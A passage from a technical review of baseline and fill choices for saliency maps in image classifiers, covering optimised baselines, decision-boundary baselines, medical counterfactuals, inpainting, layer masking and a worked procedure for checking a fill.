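|---|---|---|
| Average of all ten | 0.682 | 0.934 |
| Spaniel | 0.341 | 0.932 |
| Coucal, a bird | 0.261 | 1.000 |
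| Carousel | 0.967 | 0.968 |

The same pixels were enough to identify the coucal with the blur fill but not with the grey one. Trędowicz and colleagues conclude that the masks rely on the coarse context that blur preserves. Grey may also have counted against some classes, and the comparison favours blur because the search for the pixels used it. The comparison also lacks a control in which the whole photograph is blurred. If the classifier gave that image a high probability for "coucal", the chosen pixels would have contributed little to the identification.

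In another experiment, they kept a random, scattered 10 per cent of the pixels in 100 photographs and filled the gaps with ROAD's weighted averages of neighbouring pixels. The transformer still gave the correct class an average probability of 51.6 per cent, compared with 13.5 per cent when the visible pixels formed a box in the centre. The scattered pixels allowed the smooth fill to reconstruct much of the photograph. SEAMS masks of the same size scored 58.8 per cent, only about seven points more than the random pixels.

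### Optimising a baseline for equal probabilities

Lerma and Lucas adjusted the pixels of a black image until VGG19 gave its classes more nearly equal probabilities. The network's own weights stayed fixed. They minimised this total:

0.9 × (largest difference between a class's probability and 0.001) + 0.1 × (mean squared change from black)

The second term keeps the baseline close to black. The same procedure can aim for unequal probabilities if there is reason to expect them, for example because some classes are more common.

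The adjustment hardly changed the saliency maps for the one photograph that Lerma and Lucas show. Their maps use a hidden layer of the network, but the formula for ordinary integrated gradients suggests that the effect might be small with that method too. Every pixel in the new baseline is within about 5 of black on a scale of 255, so a pixel with a brightness of 200 has almost the same multiplier as before. A black pixel still has a multiplier near zero, so the map still misses most evidence from dark objects even though the baseline's score has improved.

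Equal probabilities also do not prove that the image carries no evidence. Suppose that raising or lowering any of VGG19's 150,528 input values by one level changes a class score by 0.0001. Changing every value in the direction that raises the score would add about 15 to it. If the directions were random, most of the effects would cancel, and the score would typically change by only about 0.04. Adversarial attacks exploit this difference. An optimised baseline may likewise be an adversarial input that looks blank but contains a faint pattern that balances the class scores of one particular network.

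A researcher can test whether the balance between class probabilities depends on fine details of the pattern by rounding the pixels to whole numbers from 0 to 255, shifting the image by one pixel, or giving it to a copy of the network trained from different random starting weights. If one class becomes much more probable again, the balance depended on those details. Lerma and Lucas do not report such tests, and their baseline includes values down to −5, which an ordinary image file cannot store.

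Trędowicz and colleagues tested their optimised masks on a second network. With 10 per cent of the pixels visible, masks made for the transformer preserved a class probability of 53.6 per cent on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network, compared with 43.9 per cent for randomly scattered pixels. The masks therefore also worked on a network that had not guided the search, although their advantage was modest.

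### Why a neutral image may not make a neutral patch

A fill that gives every class the same score when it covers the whole image can still favour one class when a patch of it sits beside an object. For example, a filter might subtract each pixel's brightness from that of the pixel to its left and output zero if the result is negative. On an all-grey image, it outputs zero everywhere except where padding creates an edge at the border. If someone pastes a grey square 50 pixels high with a brightness of 0.5 onto a sky with a brightness of 0.9, the filter outputs 0.4 at each pixel along the square's left edge, for a total of 20. If the class "television" has a positive weight for this filter, the square is evidence for a television. The same square on an equally grey road would produce no response.

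An optimised baseline also has a problem as a fill, because its faint pattern balances the class scores only as a complete image, and a patch contains just part of that pattern. Scoring the whole image is therefore a reasonable first check for integrated gradients, which starts from that image, but it is not enough for occlusion or LIME. Jain and colleagues similarly note that black remains an arbitrary choice when only part of the image is masked.

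### Baselines on the decision boundary

Morasso and colleagues offer guidelines for models with two classes. The baseline should lie on the decision boundary, where both classes have a probability of 0.5. It should also resemble the training data and be as close as possible to the input being explained. Their search for boundary points works as follows:

1. Start from a training example and calculate its probabilities. Suppose class 1 has a probability of 0.9.
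2. Choose a random example of class 0 and move towards it. The fraction of the distance to cover is the gap between the probability and 0.5, which is 0.4 here.
3. Calculate the probabilities again. If class 1 now has a probability of 0.3, move 0.2 of the way towards a random example of class 1.
4. Continue until the probability is close enough to 0.5. A scaling factor can shrink later steps to prevent loops.
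5. Repeat from other starting points, then use the boundary point closest to the input as its baseline.

The baseline's closeness to the input matters because the path from a distant baseline may cross the decision boundary several times. Integrated gradients would then mix sensitivities from parts of the boundary that have little to do with the input.

Morasso and colleagues tested the method only on artificial data. On two datasets with two features each, it found the same boundary as an exact method. Their most complex test used simulated brain images in which 53 of 5,290 features were informative. With the closest baseline, all the credits were positive. They recommend examining the average sensitivities separately, because the sign of a feature's sensitivity shows whether raising that feature favours the class.

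Photographs present harder problems. The points on a straight line between two photographs are overlays of both, which resemble neither real scenes nor the training data. The closest point on the boundary may be an adversarial input that looks identical to the photograph, and the map would then assign credit to invisible noise. With 1,000 classes, a tie between two of them leaves the other 998 scores unconstrained. If the photograph has a probability of 0.99 and the baseline 0.50, the credits add up to only 0.49.

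*Towards credible visual model interpretation with path attribution* (Akhtar and Jalwana, 2023) proposes a deliberately non-neutral baseline. The model's output for it should match the output for the photograph, but every pixel should differ by at least a chosen amount. This is meant to keep the baseline in a region where the model applies the same weights to it as to the photograph.

A simplified version of their example shows why this could matter. Suppose a model's score is *x*₁ + 4*x*₂ when both inputs are at most 1, and 4*x*₁ + *x*₂ when both are above 1. For an input of (1.5, 1.5) and a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients credits *x*₁ with 3 and *x*₂ with 4.5, even though *x*₁ has four times the weight of *x*₂ near the input. A baseline of (1.2, 2.7) has the same score as the input, 7.5, and the path between them uses only the second formula, so the credits are 1.2 for *x*₁ and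 −1.2 for *x*₂.

These credits sum to zero, as they must whenever the baseline and input have the same score. Dividing each credit by the change in its input recovers the correct weights of 4 and 1, but the credits alone do not show which input matters more. Akhtar and Jalwana's baseline may help show how the model responds to images near the photograph, but it contains as much evidence for the class as the photograph does, so it addresses a different problem.

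### Healthy versions of medical images

In medicine, the natural comparison is often with the same patient without the disease. Geiger and colleagues require a baseline to have little evidence for the disease, look like a plausible medical image and stay close to the original. They call such a baseline a counterfactual, and generate it in one of two ways:

- A variational autoencoder compresses the image into a short list of numbers. The program adjusts this list until the classifier's output moves towards "healthy", then expands it back into an image.
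- A diffusion model adds noise to the image and removes it again while generating a healthy image. This method does not use the classifier.

An ideal counterfactual differs from the original only where there is disease. Integrated gradients then gives no credit to any other pixel. For less perfect baselines, Geiger and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error:

‖map with *b* − map with *b**‖ ≤ (½*L*‖*x* − *b**‖ + *G*) × ‖*b* − *b**‖

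Here *x* is the original image, *b* the baseline and *b** the ideal counterfactual, and the double bars measure size or distance. *L* limits how quickly the model's sensitivities can change, and *G* limits how large they can be. A baseline closer to the ideal has a smaller worst-case error, though its actual error could still be larger.

They also tested this idea on healthy brain scans. They added tumour-like shapes to half of the scans and trained a classifier to detect the shapes, so the ideal baseline was known: the unaltered scan, which was an exact counterfactual. The maps became gradually less accurate as the baseline moved from the unaltered scan through the generated baselines to an image of zeros.

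For real disease, they measured how much of the credit fell outside the area annotated as diseased:

| Baseline | Oesophageal pressure | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 85% | 92% | 65% |
| Ones | 88% | 90% | 84% |
| Blurred copy | 89% | 87% | 81% |
| Random noise | 92% | 94% | 82% |
| Average of maps from 50 training images | 83% | 92% | 75% |
| Generated counterfactual, diffusion | 75% | 85% | 60% |
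| Generated counterfactual, autoencoder | 72% | 88% | 61% |

The counterfactuals left the smallest share of the credit outside the diseased area, although blur did slightly better than the autoencoder on chest X-rays. No conventional baseline was best for all three kinds of image. The average of all the healthy training images also worked poorly, leaving 81, 91 and 83 per cent of the credit outside the diseased area.

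These figures measure agreement with the annotations, which can differ from accuracy about what the classifier uses. Suppose the classifier recognises a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray, and the counterfactual changes the lung but keeps the label. The label gets no credit, however much the classifier relies on it. Checking the classifier's score on the baseline would help, because the score would stay high if the label were still strong evidence for the disease. Even with the best baselines, most of the credit fell outside the annotated area, and we cannot tell from the table whether the classifier used those pixels.

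Deletion tests did not resolve this, because their results changed with the fill and a map restricted to the annotated disease did not consistently score well. Geiger and colleagues therefore do not treat these tests as a measure of medical relevance. Counterfactuals also require a generator trained on suitable images, which may be hard to obtain for a rare disease.

### Generated content for ordinary photographs

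An image generator can also fill a gap in an ordinary photograph with content that fits its surroundings, a technique called inpainting. Inpainting avoids flat colours and, if it works well, visible edges. But the most plausible content may be what the researcher removed. Balasubramanian and Feizi give the example of a dog's snout, which the generator may draw again.

Suppose a dog photograph has a class score of 8, which falls to 5 if the snout is absent. If three out of four generated fills restore a snout and return the score to 8, the average score is 7.25, so the snout's occlusion credit is 0.75 instead of 3. The smaller number correctly measures how much the snout adds to what the rest of the picture already implies, but it greatly underestimates the effect of an absent snout.

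A researcher can ask the generator for "grass" or "an empty road" to keep the object from returning, but the new scenery may also be evidence for the object's class. The classifiers that Bersch and colleagues tested could identify a missing object's class from generated scenery far more often than chance. The class score therefore need not fall to zero, even when the fill is perfect. Using several different fills for each gap makes it easier to separate the effect of removing the object from the effect of any one fill.

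### Skipping hidden pixels in a convolutional network

Layer masking, which Balasubramanian and Feizi introduced, changes the computation instead of choosing a fill for the whole gap. The network receives the image together with a grid that marks each pixel as visible (1) or hidden (0), and updates both at every layer:

1. Set all hidden values to zero.
2. Fill a narrow strip of the hidden area next to the visible one. Each new value is the average of its known neighbours, so a cell beside values of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 becomes 0.3. Work inwards until the strip is as wide as the filter.
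3. Apply the filter to the result as usual.
4. Mark an output position as visible if the filter covered at least one visible position there, and as hidden otherwise.
5. Repeat these steps at the next layer. Where the network adds two branches together, a position counts as visible only if it is visible in both.
6. In the final averages, count only the visible positions.

The strip prevents a sudden jump from visible values to zeros, which would trigger edge-detecting filters. Without it, layer masking performs only slightly better than painting the region grey. Token dropping needs no strip, but it removes whole patches, whereas layer masking can follow an outline pixel by pixel.

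Balasubramanian and Feizi covered increasing numbers of 16×16-pixel squares in random order and calculated the average accuracy over the whole process. Some of the networks had already seen grey patches during training:

| Network | Grey patches in training | Black | Grey | Layer masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | No | 0.181 | 0.240 | 0.577 |
| DenseNet | No | 0.173 | 0.256 | 0.477 |
| ResNet-50 | Yes | 0.651 | 0.723 | 0.605 |
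| EfficientNet | Yes | 0.252 | 0.661 | 0.561 |
| MobileNet-v3 | Yes | 0.272 | 0.621 | 0.605 |

Layer masking more than doubled the ordinary ResNet-50's average accuracy. With half the squares hidden, its accuracy was still above 70 per cent. The predictions also stayed spread over many more classes, with an average entropy of 5.65, compared with 2.57 for black and 3.29 for grey.

To test how much a mask's outline matters, the researchers hid the main object in each photograph with a mask, then repeated the test with the mask cut into four pieces and each piece moved to the opposite corner. Both masks covered the same area, but only the first had the object's outline. If the outline helps the network recognise the hidden object, it raises accuracy with the first mask and narrows the gap between the two results. The gap was widest with layer masking, which suggests that this method reveals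 the least through the outline. However, the rearranged mask also leaves more of the object visible, so the gap is useful only for comparing removal methods.

Layer masking also improved LIME. When the researchers covered the 20 squares that LIME ranked highest, ResNet-50's accuracy fell to 33.4 per cent if LIME had used layer masking, 60.9 per cent if it had used grey fill and 70.1 per cent if it had used black fill. The test covered the squares with grey, which makes layer masking's advantage over grey fill more convincing.

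Layer masking requires access to the network's internal layers, and Balasubramanian and Feizi tested it on networks from 2022 and earlier. It is also a poor choice for a network that already handles grey patches well. Grey performed better than layer masking on all three networks in the lower half of the table.

### Training with masked images

Another remedy is to train the classifier on images that contain the fill. Jain and colleagues trained a new ResNet-50 with a random half of the squares blacked out in each image. Its predictions then changed far less when they covered parts of test images. The same training with dropped tokens made little difference to ViT-S, which was already stable. Each model took about 20 hours to train on four graphics processors.

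Training a model with one fill colour does not always make it robust to another. After training with grey patches, ResNet-50 also performed well with black ones, but EfficientNet and MobileNet-v3 did not. Painting regions black for an EfficientNet trained with grey patches would create a large bias that a different colour would mostly avoid.

Training does not remove every mask cue either. After training with grey patches, ResNet-50 still seemed to recognise some hidden objects, such as sunglasses and megaliths, from the mask's outline. The training masks should be unrelated to the class, or the network can learn to use them, as Bassi and colleagues' network may have done with lung outlines.

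As with ROAR, testing a retrained network cannot show what the original relied on. This matters less if the developer trains with masks from the start and deploys that same network.

### An output class for background

A developer can also add an output class for images or regions that contain none of the listed objects, and train it on scenery, blank images and masked photographs. When the input is blank, the softmax can then assign probability to this class instead of dividing it all among the object classes.

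But the extra background class does not make the other class scores equal. In the earlier three-class example, a black image scored 2 for cat, 0 for chicken and 0.5 for dog. If that class scores 8, the probability of cat falls from 74 per cent to about 0.25 per cent. The cat score is still 2 points higher than the chicken score, so a saliency map based on scores would be just as biased as before.

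The extra class can also bias maps based on probabilities. Suppose a photograph of a cat scores 8 for cat and 4 for background, and the other scores are negligible. The probability of cat is then 98 per cent. If a grey patch covers only an irrelevant corner but raises the background score to 7, the probability of cat falls to 73 per cent, even though the cat score has not changed.

Object detectors already have a background category, but they can still show these effects. The traffic-light detector that Alsallakh and colleagues studied had one, yet an input of zeros produced uneven background scores. A developer who adds a background class to a classifier would need to test it on partly covered objects as well as on blank images.

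### Which remedy suits which model

| Model | Reasonable first choice | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network trained without masks | Layer masking | Check that ordinary, unmasked images give the same output as before |
| Convolutional network trained with grey patches | The grey used in training | Test whether the outline of the mask affects the result |
| Vision transformer | Token dropping before the first self-attention layer | Keep the extra tokens, and protect sink tokens in models that store shared information on ordinary patches |
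| Medical classifier | A generated healthy version of the same image | Check the baseline's disease score and look for changes outside the diseased area |
| Model open only to queries | Occlusion with compact regions and several fills | Find out whether the service returns all class probabilities or only the top few |

Integrated gradients needs a complete baseline image, so layer masking and token dropping do not help it directly. For ordinary photographs, it is useful to compare a blurred copy with several colours because they miss different evidence. Someone who can only query a model cannot compute integrated gradients exactly or alter the layers, but can still submit masked images. If the service returns only the top few classes, the user can't calculate how evenly the model spreads probability across all classes for a blank image.

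### A procedure for checking a fill

The following example uses invented figures for a network with 1,000 classes and a photograph of a Labrador on a lawn. The candidate fill is middle grey.

1. **Score the fill alone.** Give the network an entirely grey image and record every class score and probability. If the fill depends on the photograph, as blur does, score the completely filled version of that photograph instead.

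2. **Check the target class and the spread.** Suppose "Labrador" has a probability of 0.0008, close to the 0.001 it would have if all classes were equal. However, "envelope" has 0.20 and the other classes share the rest almost equally. The entropy is about 6.0, compared with a maximum of 6.9. Grey is therefore close to neutral for "Labrador" by probability, but not for all classes. If the saliency map uses scores, compare the Labrador score with the average score of the other classes as well.

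3. **Fill a region known to be irrelevant.** A corner of the lawn may look irrelevant, but it could still be evidence for a dog. To find out, replace it with similar corners from other photographs, including some of streets and indoor floors, and blend the edges. Suppose the Labrador score changes by no more than 0.1. If painting the same corner grey lowers the score by 0.3, most of that fall comes from the fill or its outline.

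4. **Repeat with other fills and mask shapes.** Keep the covered area the same size and within the irrelevant region. These are the changes in the Labrador score:

| Fill | One square | One circle | Scattered squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | −0.3 | −0.3 | −1.9 |
| Black | −1.1 | −1.0 | −2.6 |
| Blur | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.4 |

Black lowers the score by 0.7 or 0.8 more than grey in every shape. Scattering the squares lowers it by a further 1.5 or 1.6 with either colour, so the pattern matters more than the colour. Blur appears best, but it may preserve the content it is supposed to hide. Blurring the whole dog would test this. If the probability of "Labrador" is still 0.40, and the lawn alone gives only 0.02, the blur is too weak.

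5. **Test more photographs.** A fill that works on a lawn may stand out against snow. Repeat the checks on photographs with different backgrounds and record the range of the changes as well as their average, because positive and negative errors can cancel.

6. **Report the disagreement.** Make the saliency map with at least two fills that passed the checks, such as grey and a stronger blur, and cover compact regions instead of scattered ones. Suppose 14 squares are among the 20 most credited on both maps, an overlap of 14/26, or 0.54. If both lists include the dog's face but only the grey one includes its collar, the report should say so, and should not present the collar as established evidence for "Labrador".
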